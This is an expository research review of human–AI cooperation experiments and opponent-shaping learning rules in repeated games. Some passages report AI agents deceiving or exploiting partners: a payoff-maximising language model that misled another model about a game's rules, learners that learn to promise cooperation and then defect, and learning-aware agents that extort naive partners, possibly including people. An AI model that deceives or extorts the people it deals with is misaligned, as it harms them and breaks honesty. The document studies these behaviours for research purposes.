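People might defect on a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they are more willing to exploit it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments. Participants played each game once and could not communicate with their partner, but they knew whether it was a person or an AI agent. The agents imitated choices people had made in the same games.

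The Trust game gives the clearest test. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so they have no reason to defect out of distrust. Each table cell gives the figure for a human partner, then for an AI partner.

| Game | Participants who expected cooperation | Participants who cooperated |
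|---|---|---|
| Trust, as second player | 79%, 83% | 75%, 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 52% | 49%, 36% |
| Chicken | 67%, 70% | 69%, 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78%, 79% | 86%, 80% |

The Trust game had 403 players across its two roles, and each of the other three games had about 200. People's expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game, but people cooperated less with AI in every game except the stag hunt, where the difference was not significant. In the stag hunt, defecting on a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff. People were therefore exploiting the machine for their own gain, not simply trying to beat it. In another game, players who exploited a partner's kindness felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI agent.

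Guilt matters less when a partner can retaliate. Suppose that, in the running example, exploiting a cooperator costs a player g in guilt, with g less than 1. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is then worthwhile if

γ ≥ (1 − g)/(2 − g).

The threshold discount factor for cooperation is 1/3 when g is 0.5 and 1/2 when there is no guilt. Losing that guilt would therefore change a player's behaviour only if their discount factor is between 1/3 and 1/2. A more patient player would cooperate anyway, because exploiting the partner ends cooperation. One-shot games may therefore overstate how much people would exploit a machine that retaliates, although the 2019 experiment shows that the label still matters over 50 rounds.

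People also care who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants showed much more concern and reciprocity towards a machine when they knew that its payoffs went to a person, but only weak concern when they had no information about the payoffs. More than 160 earlier studies had handled this detail in very different ways, which may explain some of their conflicting results. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the agent was earning money for an institution, and these people still exploited it in the Trust game, but an institution may not arouse the same concern as a particular person.

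The behaviour isn't universal either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people do not exploit cooperative machines in every culture.

### One machine in a group of people

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty in a repeated public goods game. The 236 people in the final sample played ten rounds in groups of three people and one program, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. Every player received 100 tokens per round, and each token paid into the common pot returned 0.375 tokens to each of the four players.

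Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.75 tokens lower with the AI label to 2.95 higher, which rules out an effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction. The label also made no detectable difference in a single prisoner's dilemma that followed.

However, players saw only the group's total contribution. Depending on the condition, the program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average, and these differences had no significant effect on what people contributed. If people barely reacted to a member who gave nothing, their indifference to its label is weak evidence of how they would treat a machine whose moves they could see. Mutzner and colleagues call the result "bounded" for this reason. They also suggest that having a human majority may matter, because Makovi and co-authors found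 a penalty in groups where people believed that all their partners were machines. That penalty disappeared when players could both reward and punish each other, but not when they could only punish.

### Fair agents and broken promises

A partner's strategy also affects how people respond when they know the partner is a machine. The experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair agents, mentioned at the end of the previous section, shows this most clearly. It was published as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The 1,152 participants were students from three Chinese cities, who each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sent two messages before every round. Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines, and the other half knew only that they could be either.

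The agents all used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and differed only in the persona described in their instructions. The selfish agents pursued their own payoff, the cooperative agents pursued the joint payoff, and the fair agents balanced the two, with slightly more weight on their own. Students who knew their partners' identity cooperated 0.11 standard deviations less with the fair agents than with people, which was not a significant difference. They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative agents than with people, and 0.97 less with the selfish agents.

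The cooperative agents always kept their promises, but people broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents. Human annotators who read the agents' reasoning judged that the fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or inequality. People broke more promises to fair agents than to other people, but they more often agreed to cooperate with fair agents, which may explain why overall cooperation was about the same with both.

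Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. This correlation doesn't show that breaking promises helps. Agents that never broke a promise were mostly those that cooperated whatever their partner did, which gives people an obvious opportunity to exploit them.

Participants also knew they would have a new partner in every round, so the experiment does not test lasting relationships. Defecting always paid more, and nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded by making cooperation seem normal. People who played with the fair agents expected more cooperation from other participants than any other group did. In a repeated game, an occasional broken promise could do much more damage, because a partner playing grim trigger would never cooperate again.

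### How S# turns a strategy into messages

The S# experiments test talk between lasting partners. Crandall and colleagues ran three user studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game with each other or with S#. The screen did not reveal who the partner was. In some conditions, both players could send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. This is cheap talk, since the messages don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to a move.

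Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, both between two people and between a person and S#. Most learning algorithms would have nothing useful to send, because their strategies consist of numbers that mean little to a person. The candidate strategies in S# are easier to describe, because each one involves a plan for both players. The program links events in the game to suitable messages. With a trigger strategy, for example, it works as follows:

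1. S# proposes its plan and threatens to punish any departure from it.
2. If the partner follows the plan, S# sends praise.
3. If the partner departs from it, S# complains. If the partner also gained by departing, S# announces a punishment.
4. Once the partner has lost what it gained, S# sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the plan again.

S# also responds to the partner's proposals if they meet its aspiration level. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it will consider a proposal to cooperate once that level is 3 or lower. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting. S# therefore gives less weight to proposals from partners who do not follow their own, and stops sending messages to those who keep ignoring its plans.

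An early version that sent messages but ignored the replies still earned much more with people in the block-sharing game than it did without messages. Announcing a plan is therefore useful even without a real conversation.

Because S# derives its messages from the strategy it is about to follow, it usually does what it proposes. It also tends to keep cooperating once both players have started. People were less reliable, and a sizeable share broke some of their commitments. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# if they had kept their word and never abandoned established cooperation. The estimate assumes that nothing else about their behaviour would have changed.

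Two copies of S# that couldn't exchange messages cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could. Messages therefore mattered more for people than for S#, which could already coordinate with a copy of itself. The study can't show whether the same messages would work if people knew a machine had sent them. In the Block Dilemma, people did know that Tibor was a robot, and its strategy signals still helped.

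### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos studied free conversation between people and a partner they knew was a machine. Their experiment had 234 participants in four groups, one of which was the 54 people who played with GPT-5.2 without communicating. After each round, a game continued with probability 0.8.

| Partner | When the players could talk | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
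|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation produced nearly all of the improvement. It also reduced the share of games in which cooperation broke down, from 64% to 27%.

The payoffs help explain why. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Because GPT-5.2 usually started by cooperating and punished defection, a participant who always cooperated could expect about 30 × 5 = 150 points in an average game of five rounds, while one who always defected could expect about 37 + 17 × 4 = 105. Participants could therefore expect to earn less by exploiting GPT-5.2, whereas exploiting the AI agents in the one-shot games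 was profitable.

Without messages, an estimated 40% of participants always defected, compared with between 2% and 6% when people could talk to the model. Before a game, GPT-5.2 nearly always stated a rule for how it would respond to the participant's moves, most often tit-for-tat. Participants stated such a rule in only 21% of their own contributions to these conversations, but they did not need to because, by stating its rule, GPT-5.2 had told them that it would cooperate and that defecting would lower their payoff.

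People also seemed more likely to cooperate unconditionally with the AI than with a person. When they could talk before every round, an estimated 40% always cooperated with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% with a human partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with people, at 40%, but its estimated share with GPT-5.2 was zero. The difference in tit-for-tat is clear (p = 0.001), while the difference in unconditional cooperation is less certain (p = 0.062). Only rounds after a defection can help distinguish unconditional cooperation from tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and these made up just 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 in this condition.

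The higher rate of cooperation with the AI is also uncertain. The gap of 8 percentage points was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. People had 120 seconds to talk to GPT-5.2 but 40 seconds to talk to each other, partly to allow for the model's delays. The two groups also played at different universities.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people almost always keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only about half of their threats. Their counts by speaker do not support this as a finding about people. In the condition with repeated talk, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 statements that contained a threat, so at least 94 of the 108 threats they could check were the model's. Some of the threats they counted as broken may not have been bluffs. A player who has just suffered a defection may offer to cooperate once more and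 threaten to punish the next defection, and Anwar and Georgalos would count that threat as broken.

There is also little evidence on whether people kept their promises. In the same condition, participants stated only 26 rules that Anwar and Georgalos could compare with their next move, and followed 22 of them (85%). GPT-5.2 followed 92% of its own. Cooperation was much higher after talking, which is better evidence that the conversations influenced people.

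### Why the experiments disagree about a machine penalty

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments gave people different reasons to cooperate.

| Experiment | Relationship | Talk | Cooperation with a known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | One round | None | Lower than with people in three of the four games above |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | At least 50 rounds | None | About 10 points lower than when people thought it was human |
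| Mutzner and colleagues | Ten rounds in a group | None | Same as with a supposed person, within 5 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | New partner every round | Two messages each before every round | Similar to people for fair agents, lower for the others |
| Anwar and Georgalos | About five rounds | Before every round | At least as high as with people |

Talk is a plausible reason the last experiment found no penalty, but it can't be the only one. Selfish and cooperative agents still faced a penalty even though they could talk well, and there was no penalty in the group experiment, which involved no talk. The partner's behaviour also matters. GPT-5.2 was cooperative but retaliated, so people had a selfish reason to cooperate with it.

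Anwar and Georgalos did not include pairs of people who could not talk, so their experiment can't show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs, pairs of people without messages cooperated in 26% of rounds, well below the 49% with GPT-5.2. But each move in that earlier experiment had a 10% chance of registering as the opposite one, which made cooperation riskier.

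The 2019 experiment best compares the effects of people's attitudes and the partner's strategy, because it varied the partner's label and its real identity separately. Over the whole game, the label changed cooperation by about 10 points and the real partner by 5. Those figures apply only to S++ in a prisoner's dilemma where the players could not talk. To learn how far talking reduces the loss of cooperation caused by the machine label, researchers would need to vary the label, the strategy and the chance to talk within one repeated game.

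### What talk can and cannot repair

Talk helps most when cooperation is already a good choice but the players do not know what to expect from each other. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, starting with cooperation is worthwhile if a player thinks the partner is at least 27% likely to reciprocate. A believable message can easily raise a player's belief above that level. Players can also use messages to agree on which of several equilibria to aim for, such as whose turn it is to take the better set of blocks. Messages do not help if the game is too short to support cooperation, as in one condition that Vespa and colleagues tested.

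Nor does talk change what a naive learner's update rule rewards. Suppose the learner in the running example promises to cooperate before every round. The partner believes the promise, and cooperates, with probability p if the learner kept its last promise and q if it broke it. Keeping a promise costs the learner 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q). It is therefore worthwhile only if

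p − q > 1/(2γ),

which is the same threshold as in a game without messages. If the partner believes every promise, p and q are equal, and each kept promise simply costs the learner 1. Making the promise still pays if it persuades the partner to cooperate. Gradient ascent then teaches the learner to promise cooperation and defect.

One language model that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise its own payoff learned to mislead a larger model about the rules of the game so that it could demand more coins. S# avoids this problem because its designers tied its messages to its intended moves. A learner that chooses its messages and moves separately lacks this safeguard, and the naive update rule does not account for how each broken promise changes what the partner will learn to believe.

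## Learning rules that account for the partner's learning

The naive learner's formula omits the learner's effect on its partner's later updates, and talking to the partner does not correct this. Researchers have therefore designed several learning rules that include this effect. Each rule assumes something about how the partner behaves or learns, because no algorithm can do well against every adaptive partner.

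The earlier calculation of when cooperation pays shows what is missing if the roles are swapped. Let p and q now be the learner's own probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Each time the partner cooperates, the partner's total payoff changes by

2γ(p − q) − 1.

At γ = 0.96, if a learner ignores its partner's moves (p = q), the partner loses 1 each time it cooperates. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the partner gains 0.54 instead. A partner that follows its own gradient will then learn to cooperate, and the learner receives 2 each time it does. The naive formula includes the payoff the learner gives up to reward cooperation but omits what it gains from the partner learning to cooperate.

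### LOLA

The rule that Foerster and colleagues call Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, adds the return to the formula. The learner assumes that its partner is naive and about to take one gradient step of size η. It then maximises the payoff it would get after that step, not the payoff it gets now. If J′ is the partner's payoff, each update replaces θ with

θ + δ [ ∂J/∂θ + η (∂J/∂φ)(∂²J′/∂φ∂θ) ].

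The first term in the brackets is the naive gradient. In the second, ∂²J′/∂φ∂θ measures how a change in the learner's strategy would change the partner's next step, and ∂J/∂φ measures how much the learner gains when the partner's strategy changes. LOLA tries to influence the partner's next step, whereas an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser predicted that step but only looked for the best reply to it.

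Suppose the partner in the running example cooperates with probability s in every round, and both players maximise their long-run average payoff. The partner's slope is then 2(p − q) − 1, which the learner can raise by increasing p or lowering q. With the extra term, the learner's own slopes are

- for p: −s + 2η[2 − (p − q)]
- for q: −(1 − s) − 2η[2 − (p − q)].

If p, q and s are all 0.5, a naive learner has a slope of −0.5 for both p and q, so it lowers them equally. With an assumed step of η = 0.25, LOLA's slopes are +0.5 for p and −1.5 for q, so the learner starts to reward cooperation and punish defection. If η is below 1/8, the slope for p is negative and LOLA lowers p too.

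The extra term also counters the decline that can follow after two learners start to reciprocate, because it pushes q back down when a naive learner would forgive more defections. This is probably why LOLA pairs kept cooperating in Hutter's simulations while naive pairs did not.

In the 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round and naive pairs −1.98, or 1.94 and 1.02 on the running example's scale. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81% for LOLA and 21% for naive learners. The 21% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs kept cooperating, because their average payoff is consistent with only about one such pair in 50. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA pairs averaged 1.83.

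Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules with each other. The table shows the results converted to the scale of the running example. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner is using LOLA.

| Player | Partner | Player's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | 1.83 | 1.86 |

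A naive player would gain by switching to LOLA, whether its partner was naive or used LOLA, but a LOLA player would lose by switching to the second-order version.

These players could read the exact numbers that determined their partner's strategy. In the Coin Game, LOLA players with this access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the partner's strategy from its moves, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that players would get by ignoring colour. The computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models.

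### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to influence a partner with less computation. They assume the partner maximises its own payoff and chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ′), where Q′ is the total payoff the partner expects from the move and β sets how strongly its choices follow payoffs. Because Q′ depends on how the learner will respond, the learner can encourage moves that benefit it by treating the partner well afterwards.

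The method works with advantages. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the round's moves turned out for that player than it expected, counting later payoffs. An ordinary policy gradient makes a move more likely in proportion to the learner's own advantage Aₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βγ A′ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ,

where A′ₜ is the partner's advantage and the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. If recent rounds have gone well for the learner, the sum is positive and the rule favours moves that help the partner. If they have gone badly, the rule favours moves that hurt the partner.

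Suppose both players in the running example begin by tossing a coin, so that each expects 1.5 per round. If the partner cooperates, the learner gets 1 more than expected on average, and if the partner defects, 1 less. When the learner itself cooperates, its own payoff is 0.5 below expectation and the partner's is 1 above. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the adjusted advantage of cooperating is therefore

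- −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31 after the partner cooperated
- −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31 after the partner defected.

Earlier rounds cancel out on average. The learner becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates and less likely to after its partner defects, which moves it toward tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues trained neural networks this way in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the networks ended up close to tit-for-tat.

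Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's correction has a similar form, under a technical assumption about how the strategies are parameterised. They also prove that the added term is zero at every equilibrium, so it never moves players away from one. This keeps good outcomes stable, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term can't move two players out of it once they have settled there.

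### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models in the same three games where naive training had produced greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, they lost only the first round. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, two greedy players would get 82.5 each and two fully cooperative players would get 127.5 each. In Trust-and-Split, they would get 27.5 and 50 each, respectively.

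| Partner | Split No-Comm (model, partner) | Trust-and-Split (model, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained the same way | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| A cooperative player | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| A greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The trained models lost little to greedy partners. By comparison, an unconditional cooperator in Split No-Comm gets only 68.3 against a greedy player, who gets 141.7. The trained models also took some advantage of partners who never retaliated, as expected of players who still pursue their own payoff. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two splitting games.

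The added term was necessary but not sufficient. Piche and colleagues also had each model play some of its training games against older versions of itself. Without this variety, the models went back to greedy play in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, learning stalled unless the researchers compared games that started from the same hidden hands, which reduces noise in the estimated advantages.

Even with every component in place, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a different open model, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left Advantage Alignment out of a comparison of methods for small networks because the paper's version of it failed a reproduction check.

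Training also requires the partner's advantages, which are calculated from the partner's rewards. This is easy if one developer trains both models, but two competing companies would have to share that information. The model doesn't need it to play after training.

### Extortion

A learner that accounts for its partner's learning does not necessarily become fair. Suppose a learner in the running example never cooperates after its partner defects (q = 0) and cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates. If the partner always cooperates, the learner averages 3 − p and the partner averages 2p. If the partner always defects, both average 1.

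| p | Learner's average with a cooperator | Cooperator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

When p is above 1/2, the partner earns more by cooperating than by defecting. If the partner responds only to its own payoff, the learner therefore does best with p just above 1/2, where the learner keeps nearly all the gains. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012 and called them extortion.

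Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that extortion is a step on the way to cooperation. Their learning-aware players treat the partner's whole training as one long game. A naive partner updates its strategy after each batch of games, while the learning-aware player remembers all the batches and maximises its total payoff over them. In a prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, they tested three situations:

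1. Learning-aware players facing naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting.
2. Two players that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other.
3. Learning-aware players that trained with a mixture of naive learners and each other learned to cooperate with each other. Without naive learners in the group, they could not escape mutual defection.

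The running example shows why two extortioners might become cooperative. If both use p = 0.8 and q = 0, each has a responsiveness of 0.8, above the threshold of 1/2, so each gains by cooperating more. As before, identical learners that take small steps keep (1 − p)² + q² constant, so they reach p = 1 when q is 0.2. From then on, they cooperate in every round.

Naive learners matter because they change quickly enough for a learning-aware player to see how its behaviour affects them. When two learning-aware players play each other, each updates only after a long series of games, so neither sees the other learn, and each again has a partner that changes for no visible reason.

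The same reasoning explains an odd result with LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA players learned to cooperate when each simulated only a few naive learning steps by its partner, but their payoffs fell when each simulated many. With many steps, the players tried to extort each other rather than always defecting, because the simulated partner differed so much from the real one that LOLA was in effect training against a naive learner.

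To use the idea with neural networks, the researchers had to correct how the learner credits its moves. If a naive partner updates after B parallel games, one move in one game has about 1/B of the influence on that update, but the updated strategy applies in all B games. Their rule, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with later payoffs from every game in the batch. Players trained with it extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although they were not told which kind of partner they had. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current game, and players that used it with the same network ended up defecting.

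COALA-PG also did well in a game that requires sequences of actions. Two players collect apples, which grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. Players trained with COALA-PG shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than players trained with other methods.

Language models can also learn to exploit a naive partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of their two small Gemma models a summary of earlier games and updated it only after its partner had updated five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, this model ended up with a payoff of 3.96 per round and its naive partner with 0.10. The naive model would have done better by defecting, since mutual defection gave each model 1, but the other model had led it into a worse strategy. This differs from extortion in the strict sense, which leaves the partner better off than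 mutual defection would.

The pair reached mutual cooperation only after the researchers changed the learning-aware model's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its highest-scoring outcome. This change was unnecessary in the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. Both models averaged 3.96 there, compared with 1.30 for two naive learners.

### Adaptation within a single game

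COALA-PG requires some players to learn quickly and others slowly. Weis and colleagues argue that one network can do both if it trains with varied partners. The network adapts to its partner within a game, as a naive learner would between games, while training changes its weights much more slowly. In their view, this explains why ordinary gradient learners cooperated after training with a mixture of learners and random fixed strategies.

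The researchers tested the explanation in three steps. First, they trained a network against only the fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best reply to each one during a game. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, which adapted by cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extortionate networks against each other, and both became more cooperative within each game and over the course of training.

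Both earlier control experiments fit this account. In one, the players trained without the fixed strategies, so they had no reason to learn to adapt. In the other, they knew each partner's identity from the start and did not need to learn this. Neither group could be extorted into cooperating, and both learned to defect.

The three steps show that each link in the explanation can occur, but they are weaker evidence that the same links produced cooperation in the mixed group, where everything happened at once. Still, the method is the simplest described so far, because it doesn't require knowing the partner's payoffs or assuming anything about its learning rule.

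### Two rules from late 2026

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, also avoid using the partner's rewards. Their learner estimates what it would get if it were in the partner's position. It predicts the partner's response b to each of its own moves a, and then values the move at

Q(a, b) + αQ(b, a),

where Q(b, a) is the learner's own value for the situation with the roles reversed. In one round of the running example with a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2α and defecting is worth 3. The learner therefore cooperates if α is above 1/2, and the same threshold applies if the partner defects.

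A learner with a high α is easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 0.7 against an ordinary PPO learner, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore also train a hostile strategy by changing the plus sign to a minus. The learner keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of a cooperative partner's. When the total passes a limit, the learner switches to the hostile strategy for a set number of rounds, then cooperates again.

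With this switch, the learner and the PPO partner together earned 5.99 of the 6 points per round that mutual cooperation yields, while two PPO learners together earned 2. The result was the same whether the researchers trained the two strategies beforehand or during play with the PPO learner. In the apple game, the version that always cooperated had the highest combined payoff, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the versions with confidence.

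The rule makes defection unprofitable without predicting the partner's updates. The partner's own gradient updates then lead it to cooperate, much as they would against a fixed tit-for-tat player. The designers built in the reciprocity, including the limit and the length of the punishment, so the experiment does not show a selfish learner discovering it. Reversing the roles works only if the partner has the same moves and ranks the outcomes similarly. The learner still cooperated when the partner's payoffs differed in size but had the same order.

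In DUOS, a method developed by Lee and colleagues, a neural network learns the rule for updating a player's strategy. After each match of 20 rounds, the network uses the record of play to calculate how much to change the player's probability of cooperating in each situation. The researchers trained it over series of 100 matches, with 40% of the training against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it. In tests, each player started with a random strategy and had access only to the moves and its own payoffs.

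In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS led naive learners to cooperate 92.9% of the time by the end of 50 matches, while cooperating only 16.4% of the time itself. This depended on how its strategy changed, because when Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, naive learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in nearly all of them by the end.

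Lee and colleagues credited both copies with their average payoff during training, which helps explain why the copies cooperated. Each had an incentive to help the other that an independent selfish learner would not have. DUOS had the best average score over five games, but in the Coin Game it came third out of five, and the rule it discovered there was almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning.

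### How people respond to extortion

All the learning-aware players in these experiments played with other programs. The closest evidence about human partners comes from experiments in which people played against fixed extortionate strategies.

McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment from *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014). In it, 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know they were playing against programs, and they would have earned the most by always cooperating. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing.

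The stronger extortionate program cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after exploiting its partner, and it always defected after its partner defected. With a partner who always cooperated, it would have averaged about €0.37 per round and the partner €0.19. It actually averaged €0.19.

Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played with, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing with extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing with generous ones.

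Refusing was a costly form of punishment. With the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Some students may not have had time to work out that cooperating paid, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

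Extortion did better when people had longer to learn and knew that their partner was a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students played against the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one for 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew that their partner was a computer. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

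| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students did not know | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Students knew | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games where students knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program had an average payoff of 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both (68% and 65%). Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, slightly more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People may demand less fairness from a machine than from a person, so telling them their partner is a machine could make them easier to extort.

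In the running example, a program with p = 0.8 and q = 0 averages 1 + 1.2s with a partner who cooperates in a share s of rounds, while tit-for-tat averages 1 + s. Extortion therefore earns more only if people cooperate with it more than five-sixths as often as they do with tit-for-tat. The students in the 2014 experiment cooperated with extortionate programs about half as often as with generous ones, but participants who knew they were playing a computer in the long games showed no such reluctance.

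Incentives and power also affect whether extortion works between people. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Extortioners then held out against punishment, and their partners gave in. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that, in one treatment, extortionate players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents, while those who did not extort earned 22.1 cents. Their partners earned 16.1 cents.

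A learning-aware algorithm playing with people would therefore have an incentive to extort those who give in and to treat the others more fairly. Most current methods could not learn to do this directly from people. LOLA assumes that the partner takes gradient steps, and Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training. The DUOS tests lasted 1,000 rounds, twice as long as the longest games students played with the extortionate programs.

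The networks that Weis and colleagues trained would be easier to test, because they adapt within a game of 100 rounds. But the researchers trained them against fixed strategies chosen at random and other learners that maximised their own payoff. To prepare such a network for people, its designers would also need to train it with partners that turn down a profitable arrangement because it is unfair.
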